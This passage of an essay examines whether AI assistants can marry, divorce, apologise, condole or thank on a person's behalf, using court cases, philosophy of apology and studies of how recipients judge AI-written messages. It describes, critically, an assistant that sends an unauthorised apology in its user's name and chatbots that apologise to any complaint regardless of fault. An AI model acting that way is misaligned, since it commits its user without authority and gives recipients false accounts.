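One reason to require people to act in person is that a proxy might exploit the power to act for them. In *Luster v. Luster*, a Connecticut court had appointed two daughters as guardians of their father, Donald, who had Alzheimer's disease. When his wife, Gloria, filed for legal separation, the daughters sought a divorce on his behalf because they suspected her of abusing him. Gloria objected that guardians with this power could end marriages for money or out of spite. The trial judge sided with her, following the rule in most states. An appeals court reversed the decision, partly because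 a ban on such suits could leave a vulnerable person in an abusive marriage.

Short of a ban, a court can require a guardian with a conflict of interest to get its approval in advance, an approach Boni-Saenz favours. Many powers of attorney must also list certain dangerous powers, which lawyers call "hot powers", one by one, such as the power to give away the principal's property. A similar rule for AI assistants would prevent anyone from interpreting Nadia's instruction to keep things running smoothly as granting a hot power.

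The worry about abuse is weaker in one respect when the proxy is software, because an AI assistant has no inheritance to gain and no resentment of the user's spouse. But Boni-Saenz notes that professional guardians, who are unlikely to have such family conflicts, may still make decisions that increase their profits. The company that supplies an assistant has the same incentive and could configure the assistant to favor its own interests, as the coffee retailer in Nickel's example did with driving directions. Someone with access to Nadia's account, such as her brother, could also give the assistant instructions in her name, while a human agent might notice that they came from him.

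The usual legal protection against a disloyal agent is also missing when the agent is software. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that an agent owes the principal loyalty and acts under her control, and that a relationship lacking either is not agency. The agent must interpret instructions as the principal would wish when the agent acts. An agent who secretly profits from the principal's business legally wrongs her. Software cannot owe Nadia any duty, so she would have to show that its supplier owed her a comparable one. On balance, the risk of abuse is at least as good a reason for excluding software proxies as for excluding human ones, though the likely abusers are the people who control the software.

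### Evidence of a real decision

Requiring someone to act in person also lets other people see that she made a decision. In *Worthy v. Worthy*, a Georgia case from 1867, a father sued for divorce on behalf of his daughter Mary, who was in an asylum, alleging that her husband had committed adultery. The court refused. The father might well have been outraged by the adultery, but nobody could know whether Mary was. Boni-Saenz observes that such decisions are hard to predict because people make them rarely and in private, often without explaining why.

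Formalities help show what a person has chosen. Matsumura (2017) describes them as the most common way for couples to signal whether they have chosen marriage, although a court can also look at how the couple behaved. Similarly, many American states accept a will without witnesses if the person making it wrote it by hand.

The need for evidence is a stronger reason not to use an AI proxy that decides what to say than not to use a human one. A brother who carried a message can tell a court what he heard. If an AI assistant can use Nadia's email account, an email from it shows only that she or the assistant wrote it, and the assistant may have guessed what she wanted.

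When the assistant only delivers a decision, it may leave better evidence than a person would. A stored copy of Nadia's instruction is more reliable than a brother's memory, as long as the court can be sure the instruction came from her. Better records could therefore resolve much of this objection, as they have for contracts people make online.

If an AI assistant took marriage vows for Nadia before she had considered marrying Daniel, she would not be married to him, even if the assistant had correctly predicted that she would choose to marry him. An assistant that had read twenty years of her messages might predict her decisions better than a guardian could, but more evidence about what she would have chosen cannot make her married.

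### Acts that consist in the person's own choice

Under the Mental Capacity Act, a deputy may consent to surgery on someone who lacks capacity, but nobody may consent to sex on her behalf. This is probably because surgery can be good for a patient whether or not she chooses it, so another person can judge whether it is in her interests. Sex and marriage, however, require each person's own willingness, which a proxy cannot supply. An election similarly counts what citizens chose, not what a proxy thinks they would have chosen.

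Boni-Saenz rejects this reasoning for people who have lost capacity. If nobody may seek a divorce for a woman with dementia, the law in effect keeps her married. A relative who knew her well could probably express her wishes better than a default rule does. Health care decisions support this argument. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that no decisions are more personal, yet the law increasingly lets other people make them. The Illinois Supreme Court made a similar comparison in 2012, when it allowed guardians to seek a divorce. It could no longer see why divorce differed in kind from a decision to refuse life support.

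This is a good argument about outcomes, because somebody needs to be able to get a woman out of an abusive marriage. But a court could end the marriage without claiming that she chose to end it, just as courts approve adoptions to which a parent has not consented. The argument also gives little support to delegation by Nadia, who can still marry by making the decision herself if her assistant may not make it for her. Boni-Saenz excludes delegation by people with capacity from the article, and wants judges to be suspicious of any guardian who arranges a ward's marriage.

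The requirement of a person's own choice excludes human and software proxies equally, so no improvement in AI will weaken it. If Nadia has already made a decision and an assistant only passes it on, the assistant can fairly be described as a tool, like a pen, and she has acted in person. But if she told the assistant to find her a suitable husband and accept him, she would not have chosen the husband herself, even if the law treats the software as a tool rather than a legal person.

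## Apologies

No statute requires people to apologize personally, so if an apology fails when a proxy makes it, the reason must lie in what an apology is.

### The parts of a full apology

The philosopher Nick Smith gives the strictest account of apology in *I Was Wrong* (2008). He lists twelve features of the weightiest kind, the *categorical apology*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* summarises. In a categorical apology, the offender gets the facts right, accepts blame, and is the person responsible. She addresses each harm separately, so that she cannot confess to a small one and leave out a large one. She identifies the moral principles she broke and endorses them. She treats the victim as someone entitled to an answer, regrets what she did without reservation, and delivers the apology to the victim. Afterwards she reforms and makes amends. She means what she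 says and feels a fitting emotion, such as guilt or sorrow.

Few apologies meet this standard, and Smith uses it as a benchmark. In *Just Apologies* (2013), he explains that he would rather ask what an apology achieves than whether it "is or is not" one. Other lists are shorter. According to Kureha's *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (2023), the sociologist Nicholas Tavuchis, in *Mea Culpa* (1991), treats admitting the act and admitting that it was wrong as a single element, and adds an expression of regret.

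Most of what these writers ask for falls under five headings. A proxy can do part of the work under each.

| Part | What a proxy can convey | What only the offender can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the wrong | The facts, if it knows them | Why she did it, and her agreement that it was wrong |
| Accepting blame | Her statement that she was to blame | The decision to accept blame |
| Remorse | A description of her remorse | The remorse |
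| Resolve to change | Her promise, and any repayment | The resolve, and keeping to it |
| Address to the wronged person | The message | The decision to answer to that person |

Accepting blame is a decision because an accused person has other options. Kureha sets out four replies to a complaint. The accused person can deny doing it, justify it as right, excuse it by saying that they were not responsible, or apologise, which means admitting that they did it, that it was wrong and that they were responsible. An assistant that apologises for someone therefore makes this choice for them and gives up the other three replies.

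The need to address the wronged person is less obvious. In *Rights and Duties of Apology*, Cohen (2024) answers a critic, Mark LeBar, who wondered why an offender could not simply wear a sandwich board asking the public to respect him less and his victim more. Cohen replies that an apology, unlike the sandwich board, offers the victim an account that she may accept or refuse.

He then considers a harder case, in which an offender fills a diary with remorse but never contacts the victim. She comes across the diary and reads it, the offender learns that she has read it, and she learns that he knows. Cohen thinks this chain of events does much of what an ordinary apology does, and might be enough in some relationships.

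Suppose an assistant with access to Nadia's private notes finds a passage in which she is ashamed of how she treated Tom, and forwards it to him. Nadia would have good reason to be furious with the assistant. But Cohen's reasoning suggests that once she and Tom each knew what the other knew, Tom would have something close to an apology, because the account and the shame were hers. If the assistant had written the passage itself after reading a complaint from Tom, he would have no such account to discover.

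Helmreich (2015) observes in *The Apologetic Stance* that a sincere apology gives the victim a lasting reason to resent the offender less, and sometimes to release her from further duties of repair. A victim who relies on an apology that the offender never made may give up resentment or a claim to repair without having such a reason.

### "Sorry for the delay"

Many messages containing the word "sorry" do not attempt any of this. One example is a bank's recorded apology to callers for the wait. *Chatbot apologies* calls such messages *rote apologies* and remarks that the bank might as well play music. Other messages, such as "I'm sorry you had a bad day", express sympathy without admitting fault.

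There seems little harm in letting a machine apologise for minor faults. Kureha discusses Erica, an android that says "I'm sorry, I didn't hear what you said" when its speech recognition fails. He generally worries that an apologising robot draws blame away from the people who built it, but he thinks Erica may apologise because those people have done nothing seriously wrong. He contrasts Erica with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted hate speech after malicious users encouraged it to. Microsoft had failed to test Tay properly against such users, so it was right for the company to apologise itself rather than have Tay do so.

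The seriousness of the wrong is a better guide than the wording to whether an apology should be delegated. "Sorry for the delay" is a courtesy to a colleague who has waited two days for slides. When a landlord says it to a tenant who has spent three weeks of winter without heating, it is either an apology for a wrong or an attempt to avoid making one. A useful check is whether the recipient could reasonably ask for an explanation. The tenant could, but it would be odd for the colleague to demand one.

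If Tom and four others simply started the review without Nadia, her "sorry I missed it" is good manners. But if Tom had cut short a holiday because she insisted on that date, he has a grievance. Her assistant could see from her calendar that she was absent, but probably not how her absence affected him.

### Machines that apologise for themselves

Two arguments suggest that no current machine can properly apologise for a wrong. Both concern a machine's own mistakes.

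After arguing that a machine like RobotCop can warn and assert, Green and Michel briefly argue that it cannot apologize sincerely as long as machines have no experiences. A sincere apology requires the speaker to feel regret or remorse, and these feelings require conscious experience. They expect people who think about this to reject apologies from machines and others to be taken in. On Austin's account, however, an insincere apology is hollow but still an apology, so their argument does not show that a machine's apology is void.

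*Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues for the stronger conclusion that chatbots do not apologize at all. It first measures chatbots against Smith's twelve features. One of these is appropriate emotion, which was missing when Microsoft's Copilot told a user that it understood how frustrating his loss must be. But Smith's list is only a benchmark, so falling short of it shows that chatbots apologize poorly, not that they fail to apologize. The paper therefore adds three arguments of its own.

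An apology, like an umpire's call, is an act that a speaker needs the right standing to perform. Even a chatbot that had beliefs and could assert them might lack that standing.

Another argument against delegating apologies is that an apology requires beliefs about oneself, because the offender has to see the wrong as her own. A chatbot learns to write "I" from other people's sentences, and repeating those sentences does not give it beliefs about itself. Similarly, a person who hears someone say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry and does not start to think of herself as angry.

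They also argue that accepting an apology means treating the offender as someone who can commit to behaving differently. Many of the chatbots they had in mind kept no memory between conversations. This point about memory is the weakest part of the case, since they concede that some versions do remember. They reply that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, the improvement would not come from any decision expressed in the apology.

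Magnus and colleagues consider whether users could simply pretend that a chatbot has apologised. Some philosophers think that people treat a chatbot's statements as assertions in a kind of make-believe, which is useful because people can learn about the world from the statements if they are reliable. Pretending that a chatbot has apologised has no such benefit, because an apology is about the speaker, and the user gets only a fiction about the chatbot's feelings. Magnus and colleagues allow an exception for a system that apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because users could at least learn from its apologies how serious a mistake was.

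### Carrying a person's apology

Most of these objections don't apply when an assistant passes on an apology that Nadia has decided to make. She has the standing to apologize because she wronged Tom, and "I" refers to her. The remorse and the commitment to do better must be hers, and the assistant needs them no more than a postman does. Neither argument shows that a machine cannot deliver a person's apology.

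However, the paper's observation that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis, does apply to proxies. The user in the Copilot exchange wrote that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, and then asked what the topic had been. An assistant with the same habit, writing in Nadia's name, would apologise to anyone who was cross with her. Tom would learn nothing new from such an email, because it would show only that he had complained.

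Kureha worries that when a robot apologises in its own voice, people may blame the robot and overlook its makers. The problem is different if an assistant apologises as Nadia, because people then blame the right person, but she has not accepted the blame.

Even an authorised apology can go badly if the offender uses a machine to avoid appearing in person. Kureha recounts an episode of a Japanese comic in which Ryotsu, whose reception robots have malfunctioned, sends a "Sorry Robot" to apologise at a press conference. The public is outraged, and a colleague calls his attitude "not at all sincere". Ryotsu had authorised the robot, so it would be hard to call the apology void for lack of authority. But he had avoided facing people who were angry with him, and they took this as a sign that he was not very sorry. An apology delivered by an assistant may therefore be valid but worth very little,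 particularly when the offender could easily have come in person.

### The letters of Michae Win

In February 2026 a New Zealand judge had to decide how much an AI-written apology was worth. Michae Ngaire Win, aged 37, had pleaded guilty in the Christchurch District Court to arson, burglary, common assault and resisting police. The Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* reports that she had burned down the house she was renting and, in a later incident, bitten a police officer's arm. Her lawyer, Cindy Lee, told the court that Win had written two letters of apology, one to the judge and one to the victims.

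Judge Tom Gilbert tested the two apology letters from the defendant, Win, by asking two AI tools to write a letter telling a judge that an offender was remorseful. From the results, he concluded at once that AI had generated both of Win's letters, with "tweaks around the edges", according to the transcript quoted in the ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI to write apology*. The test was rough, since letters of remorse resemble one another whoever writes them, but Win then admitted that she had used AI to "help".

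Lee argued that some defendants cannot find the right words and that nobody should blame them for using technology. Gilbert partly agreed. He called AI "a good tool" and said that not everyone is good with words and that he did not think poorly of Win for using it. But he said that using it for an apology "undermines the sentiments", and that when it is unclear whether remorse is genuine, "simply producing a computer-generated letter does not really take me anywhere".

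Lee had asked for a 10 per cent reduction for remorse. Gilbert allowed 5 per cent and said even this "might be viewed as reasonably generous", Landymore reports in *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*. He started from 45 months and took off 15 per cent for the guilty pleas, 20 per cent for background and mental health, and 5 per cent for remorse, which left 27 months in prison. He also ordered Win to pay $3,000 in reparations. The full 10 per cent for remorse would have shortened the sentence by about another ten weeks.

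His two criticisms differ in strength. If AI use undermines an apology, it counts against the defendant. If the letter does not help the judge assess her remorse, it counts neither for nor against her. The second criticism is easier to defend because it follows from how evidence works. Suppose that nine in ten remorseful defendants submit a good letter, but only three in ten unrepentant ones make the effort. A good letter then triples the odds that the defendant is remorseful. If AI makes the letter so easy that nine in ten unrepentant defendants submit one too, a good letter no longer changes the odds, and remorseful defendants can't distinguish themselves by submitting one.

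A generated letter is weak evidence of remorse, but it isn't evidence that the sender feels none. The prosecutor, Jade Lancaster, accepted that Win's use of AI did not mean she lacked remorse.

Courts will have to look for evidence that is harder to produce. Many lawyers already ask clients to write such letters by hand, according to LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* (2026), but anyone can copy out a generated letter. It would be better for the client to sit down with the lawyer and explain in her own words why the letter reflects her feelings, as LawFuel also suggests. A defendant's conduct since the offence may matter even more. A police prosecutor told the court that Win had offered to pay reparation but had saved nothing towards it since pleading guilty in March 2025. Lee replied that this did not disprove remorse either.

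Gilbert was deciding how far remorse should shorten Win's sentence, not whether she had apologised to her victims. A letter can fail to persuade a judge and still be an apology to the person it addresses. If Win read the letter to her victims, meant it and chose to hand it in, she apologised to them with help. If she had barely read it, she may have given them only a document that looked like an apology. It is also unclear how much the AI affected the outcome, since Gilbert might have allowed 5 per cent for a letter she had written unaided.

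### Spokespersons and lawyers

Institutions often apologise through other people, which seems to refute the idea that an offender must apologise herself. In June 2024 David Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, appeared before a US congressional subcommittee, turned to face relatives of people who had died in crashes of the company's aircraft, and apologised on behalf of everyone at Boeing. Cohen holds that this "was Boeing apologizing", because the company's norms gave Calhoun the power to speak for it. Similarly, Holder (2017) holds in *Whose Wrong Is It Anyway?* that an official apology succeeds only if the speaker is in a position to speak for the public concerned and is clearly speaking in that capacity.

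Philosophers disagree about where the remorse should come from. For Cohen, a company's remorse consists of the feelings of the people in it, combined in some complicated way. Boeing's remorse would therefore be in doubt if Calhoun had secretly been delighted by the deaths, or if factory workers were betting on how many passengers would die. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another approach, in which the representative's feelings are not essential and people should judge the apology by what follows, such as compensation or changed practices. Helmreich argued in his doctoral dissertation that countries, courts and companies can sincerely apologise because apologising depends more on dispositions to act than on emotions.

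If Helmreich is right, feeling also matters less to individual apologies, which somewhat weakens Green and Michel's argument. But the disposition must still be the offender's own, and an assistant cannot make Nadia disposed to treat Tom better by telling him that she is.

The comparison with Boeing also fails for a simpler reason. A company can speak only through people, so nobody can complain that Boeing sent Calhoun instead of coming itself, but Tom can make that complaint about Nadia. And because a spokesperson normally announces an apology that the institution has already decided to make, the practice of using spokespeople supports letting an assistant deliver an apology but not letting it decide that one is due.

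A company could reasonably leave small apologies to an AI system. If it has decided to apologise for every lost parcel and refund the postage, a machine can carry out the policy. Having a machine read Calhoun's words to the families would be different. It could convey the same facts and commitment to safety, but nobody who had run the company would have faced them. Smith warns that collective apologies can let individual wrongdoers hide their personal blame, and using a machine to apologise would make that easier.

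An apology need not be in the offender's own words. A client who reads her lawyer's draft, agrees with it and signs it has apologised, even if she could not have written any of it herself. But this does not show that a lawyer could apologise for her without consulting her.

There are strong reasons to consult a lawyer before apologizing. A categorical apology admits guilt, which Smith says can be "legal suicide" in an adversarial system. Some malpractice insurers will void a doctor's policy if she tells an injured patient too much. If a doctor's AI assistant answered a patient's complaint with a warm and specific apology, she could lose both a lawsuit and her insurance over an incident she might have been able to justify.

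Smith describes the abuse to worry about, in which an unrepentant executive has her attorney feign contrition so that an injured person will settle a claim. Under Austin's scheme, this is an insincere apology, and the injured person has a serious grievance because she gave up money in return for it. AI makes such an apology cheaper to produce, but the executive is to blame whether an attorney or an AI writes it.

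There are also businesses that hire out people to apologise for what their clients did. Kureha uses these "apology agencies" to argue that it is unfair to forbid robots from doing what society tolerates in humans. But the fact that people buy a service is poor evidence that it works. A victim who knows that the visitor is a hired stranger has at best received a message from the client, and one who doesn't know has heard a confession from someone who never harmed her. Kureha ends by urging roboticists to question bad human habits of apology instead of copying them.

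### One wrong and three replies

Suppose Nadia presents Tom's analysis to the company's directors as her own. He emails her while she is on a flight: "I've seen the slides. That was my work, and my name isn't on it." Her AI assistant could reply in several ways.

**The assistant apologises unasked.** Within a minute, it replies as Nadia: "You're right, and I'm sorry. I should have credited you, and it won't happen again." The email goes to the right person and contains a description of the wrong, an acceptance of blame, an expression of remorse and a promise to change, but Nadia supplied none of this. She may not know that Tom is upset. She may think that she did credit him, or that the analysis was mostly hers, in which case she would have denied the wrong or justified what she did.

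Nadia is best described as not having apologised. Tom does not know this, and if he drops his complaint, he does so because of a text that no person meant. The email could also hurt Nadia if a manager later investigates and reads it as her admission of fault.

When she lands, she will seem to withdraw an apology if she disowns the email, but if she keeps quiet, Tom will go on believing something false about her. Silence may be enough to adopt a spokesperson's factual claim, as Ludwig holds, but it is a poor way to accept blame, because Tom cannot tell whether she has even looked at the email. She can still write to him, tell him that the assistant sent the first reply, and apologise. That would be a real apology, but it would be harder to make, and Tom might reasonably wonder whether she wrote it.

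**The assistant drafts a reply for her to adopt.** It writes the same sentences but holds them until she lands. She stops at "I should have credited you" because it makes the omission sound like an oversight, and changes it to "I took your name off the last slide because I wanted the directors to think it was mine." The assistant could not have written that, since only she knew it. She adds that she will write to the directors that evening, then sends the email.

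The apology is hers, although much of the wording came from a machine. It would have been hers even if she had changed nothing, provided she had read the draft and decided that it was true. Sending it unread from the baggage hall would have been almost the same as the first case, because she would have decided to send Tom something without knowing what she was admitting.

**It says only that she will be in touch.** The assistant replies under its own name:

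> Nadia is on a flight and hasn't seen your message yet. I've flagged it for her, and she will reply herself. This is an automatic reply from her AI assistant.

The reply contains no "sorry", because even a mild one would start to answer Tom's complaint. It also leaves out how Nadia will feel when she reads his email. The assistant can check every statement in it except the commitment that Nadia will reply, which she must have authorised in advance.

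Tom has to wait a few hours, and he may find the reply cold. But he still has his complaint, and Nadia can still deny, justify, excuse or apologise. It is harder for her to do nothing, because Tom now knows that his email is waiting for her and that she is supposed to answer it. If she had missed the email, he might have put her silence down to a full inbox.

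## Condolences and thanks

Offering condolences is simpler than apologising because there is nothing to admit or explain. If Tom's father dies, Nadia only needs to know about the death and say something kind to Tom, which she can do in one sentence. Thanking him for a favour is about as easy. Austin held that condolences without sympathy are hollow but not void, and the same is presumably true of thanks without gratitude. So if Nadia asks an assistant for a few lines of condolence, then reads and sends them, she has offered Tom her condolences.

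Tom may be disappointed to learn that Nadia used an AI to write her condolences. He already knows that his father is dead, and he could have guessed that his colleagues were sorry. The new information in a condolence is that Nadia stopped what she was doing and thought about him. Thanks carry more information, because they give someone credit. If Nadia thanks Tom for rescuing a presentation, he can show her message to anyone who asks who did the work, and it hardly matters for that purpose who chose the words. But someone who nursed a friend through an illness wants more from a thank-you letter than a record of the help.

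### An email after a shooting

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. On 16 February an office at Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's school of education, emailed its students and staff about the shooting. HuffPost reports that two administrators signed the email, which urged people to "come together as a community". Small print at the bottom described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT.

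Laith Kayat, a Vanderbilt student whose sister attended Michigan State, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". The next evening Nicole Joseph, an associate dean, sent an apology calling the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment" (The Vanderbilt Hustler, *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, 2023). She stood by the email's message of inclusivity (see also Los Angeles Times, *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students*, 2023), but said that using ChatGPT "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values. Two associate deans then stepped back from their duties (Castillo, *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting*, 2023).

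Kayat complained that the office had responded to the shooting without thinking about it, which made the response worth little to him. Nobody claimed that the office had failed to respond. Two people had signed the email, and Joseph still agreed with what it said.

The email had other faults, however. According to The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*, it focused on steps towards a safe and inclusive environment and did not mention any Vanderbilt service that students could contact for support. A committee could have written an equally impersonal email without a chatbot. To find out how much of the anger was about ChatGPT, someone would have to show people the same message with and without the small print disclosing its use.

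### The same words with a label

Khadpe, Wenzel, Loewenstein and Kaufman did this with text messages in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They asked participants to imagine planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. One of the two was in charge and the other suggested changes, which people at a community meeting then harshly criticised. John texted an apology if the suggestions were his, or blamed the participant by text if they were the participant's. GPT-4 generated all the messages, and half the participants saw a line saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI".

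In the first study, 119 people answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 9. Would a warm person ever communicate the way John did? Would a cold person? A message is evidence about John's character only if the two answers differ, so Khadpe and colleagues combined them into a *signal-validity score*:

> score for warmth = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

Suppose a participant answers 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one. Her score is 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 0.75, so she thinks the message fits a warm person three times as well as a cold one. Another participant answers 6 to both questions. His score is 6 ÷ (6 + 6) = 0.50, so the message does not help him decide which kind of person John is. A score below 0.50 would point towards coldness.

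The apology's average score was 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed the apology's value as evidence that John was warm. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

The second study had 280 participants and added versions in which people at the meeting loved the plan, so that John could thank the participant or brag about his own contribution. This time participants rated John himself, from 1 to 7, on traits such as kindness and trustworthiness.

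| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops in John's warmth ratings for apologies and thanks were statistically significant, but the small rises for bragging and blaming were not. If people thought badly of anyone who used AI, his ratings should have dropped in all four rows. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat an AI-assisted thank-you as weaker evidence of warmth, not as evidence of coldness.

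They also asked the people who saw the label why John had used AI, and counted 145 reasons in the answers. The most common, given 73 times, was that he needed help finding the right words. Another 30 reasons were about the sensitive subject and 22 were about saving time. Only 11 were that he was lazy, and 9 suggested that he did not care about the other person. People did think he was less competent, by about 0.6 of a point across all the messages.

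This is good support for their conclusion, but the study had no group in which John sent nothing. If an AI-assisted thank-you is merely weak evidence of warmth, a friend who sends one should seem at least as warm as a friend who sends nothing. Without that group, the study cannot make this comparison, which is the one that matters for someone too busy to write.

### When AI writes the whole message

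John had help with parts of his messages, whereas Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied senders who had AI write the entire message. They asked 647 Americans to imagine an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. For some participants, Alex was a close friend expressing thanks, and for others a colleague giving feedback or a stranger applying for a job. One group learned that Alex had written every word. A second learned that Alex had generated the entire email with a chatbot and changed nothing. A third learned that it could be either, and a fourth heard nothing about AI.

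Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and thoughtfulness, which Zhu and Molnar combined into a single score with an average near zero. Alex scored 0.39 when he wrote the email himself and −0.94 when he used a chatbot. The difference, about 1.7 standard deviations, is very large for a study of this kind. One participant wrote that they felt hurt that Alex "didn't even take the time to thank me himself", and another called Alex lazy and insincere.

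These comments seem to treat AI use as worse than weak evidence of warmth. A possible explanation is that people forgive a friend who needs help with wording but think less of one who hands over the whole job. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different messages and traits, but a larger project also found harsh judgements. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants. Participants had little criticism for people who used AI for code or schedules. They saw those who used it for love letters, apologies or wedding vows as less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even if those people finished the text themselves, had good reasons and were honest about it. Everett thinks this is because observers infer that such people "care less about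 the task and what it represents".

All of this applies only when the recipient knows. The participants who heard nothing about AI gave Alex 0.43, about the same as those who knew that Alex had written the email. Those who learned that it could be either gave 0.13, and Zhu and Molnar used this figure to work out how likely they thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. If people weigh the two possible impressions of Alex by their probabilities, and *p* is the probability of AI, then

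> 0.13 = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94)

which makes *p* about 0.2. So even straight after a reminder that chatbots can write emails, people put the chance at about one in five. Yet 46 per cent of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later found the same pattern. It involved 654 people and used new messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who often use AI themselves were no more suspicious of others.

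For now, then, an AI-written condolence will usually comfort Tom as much as any other, provided nobody tells him an AI wrote it. That hardly justifies sending one, because if Nadia never sat down to write to him, she has misled him about what made the message worth having. The objection is then that the message wrongs him, rather than that it is worth less.

### Time, thought and the sender's own words

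Zhu and Molnar explain the penalty with signalling theory, which economists developed to work out when people should believe what others show them about themselves. A signal is more credible if it is hard to fake, easy to verify or requires a sacrifice from the sender. A chatbot lets anyone produce a long, personal message with little effort, which is why the judge could learn so little about Michae Win's remorse from her letters.

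Participants in the second experiment also estimated how much mental effort had gone into the message and how accurately it reflected the sender's feelings. Dolan reports that lower ratings on these two questions completely explained, statistically, why people thought less of the AI user. But people who already disliked the sender might have rated the effort lower for that reason.

Varying the effort directly would be more convincing. Kim (2026), in *Does it matter who wrote it?*, is doing so with a thank-you note from a coworker. Everyone reads the same note, but they are told that AI wrote none, half or all of it, and that the coworker spent either 20 seconds or 20 minutes on it. People then rate how appreciated they feel from 0 to 10. The note scored 8.4 when the coworker had supposedly written it unaided in 20 minutes. When AI had supposedly written all of it, it scored 5.8 if it took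 20 minutes and 2.4 if it took 20 seconds. Time made a large difference, but even the 20-minute AI note scored lower than one written unaided in 20 seconds. These are early results from 165 people in six groups, posted on a personal page, and they could easily change. If they hold up, recipients want the sender's own words as well as the sender's time.

Some readers object even to a small amount of help from AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that one reader of a letter of encouragement that was 30 per cent AI-written would have preferred a few words in the writer's "own voice" to a long letter.

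The objection may not be specific to machines. A 2023 study by Liu at Ohio State University, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, looked at people who get help with maintaining a relationship. Whether the help came from AI or another person made no significant difference to how much effort the partner seemed to have made or how satisfied people were with the relationship. Friends would probably also be disappointed to learn that a man had his sister write his thank-you letters.

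Khadpe and colleagues worry that when everyone has this kind of help, people may have to write ever more effusive messages to make the impression a plain one used to make. Handwritten notes and stumbling apologies may also become more valuable because a machine did not produce them.

Senders see delegation differently from recipients. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would leave to an AI agent. Participants were more willing to hand over communication than most other parts of life, but less willing to delegate where they feared that life would become less fulfilling. That fear has some basis for thanks. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), an experiment on AI support for writing about gratitude, participants reported more life satisfaction and gratitude after writing than before,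 but also more negative feelings. This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that writing caused the changes, but if it did, Nadia also loses something when an assistant thanks people for her.

### When using AI looks like effort

Some people react to AI use in the opposite way. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice about dealing with other people. Most said they would take someone else's use of AI as a sign of genuine effort. When one woman, Kelly, discovered that her mother was asking a chatbot how to talk to her, she was so touched that she nearly cried. A few disagreed, such as Phoebe, who thought people who did this were taking a shortcut in getting to know her.

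This doesn't contradict the experiments, because the interviews were about a different use of AI. The interviewees asked AI to explain a quarrel or suggest an approach, then generally wrote their own messages. They disliked AI's wording with friends and partners because it sounded artificial. They also knew from experience how long it can take to get useful advice from a chatbot. Wan and Hwang recruited them as users of AI, not as people who had received its output, so Kelly's story is unusual in coming from a recipient.

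Effort can explain both sets of results. Alex used a chatbot to avoid spending time on a friend, whereas Kelly's mother spent more time thinking about her daughter when she used one. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of romantic messages, similarly reports that not all partners who learned about AI use objected. Their reaction seemed to depend on whether they saw it as care or as handing off something the sender should have said themselves.

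In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested a use of AI that is clearly on the right side of this line. They built a platform where 968 people tried to console a language model that described realistic troubles, and found that this practice made people better at expressing empathy themselves. If Nadia dreaded writing to Tom and rehearsed with a chatbot first, she would be giving him more of her attention than if she just sent a card.

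### Grief and full delegation

There is good evidence that AI can produce comforting words. Kumar and colleagues note that people often judge AI's replies more empathic than human ones when they don't know the source, but feel less heard when they believe a reply came from AI. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* suggests that language models have learned a template for expressing empathy that people like.

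An AI that speaks for itself may even have an advantage. In six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people worried less about being judged when support came from AI, and that AI showed more empathy than they had expected. If Tom cannot sleep and talks to a chatbot about his father, he may feel better, and he knows he is talking to an AI. None of that carries over to an email signed by Nadia, because Tom expects the comfort to come from her and will be disappointed in her if he learns that she didn't write it.

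How a grieving person would react is still largely guesswork. Participants in most of these experiments imagined the friend, the favour and the offence, and many were paid a dollar or two. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that its participants may not have really needed empathy, and that people who do, such as palliative care patients, might be more reluctant to accept it from a machine. But a bereaved person with sixty messages to read may not care how any of them was written.

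The labels are also artificial, since few people disclose AI use in their condolences, and the criticism Vanderbilt received for doing so is unlikely to have encouraged others. The experiments therefore measure how people react when they are told AI was used, which is a fair guide to how they react when a sender admits it or gets caught.

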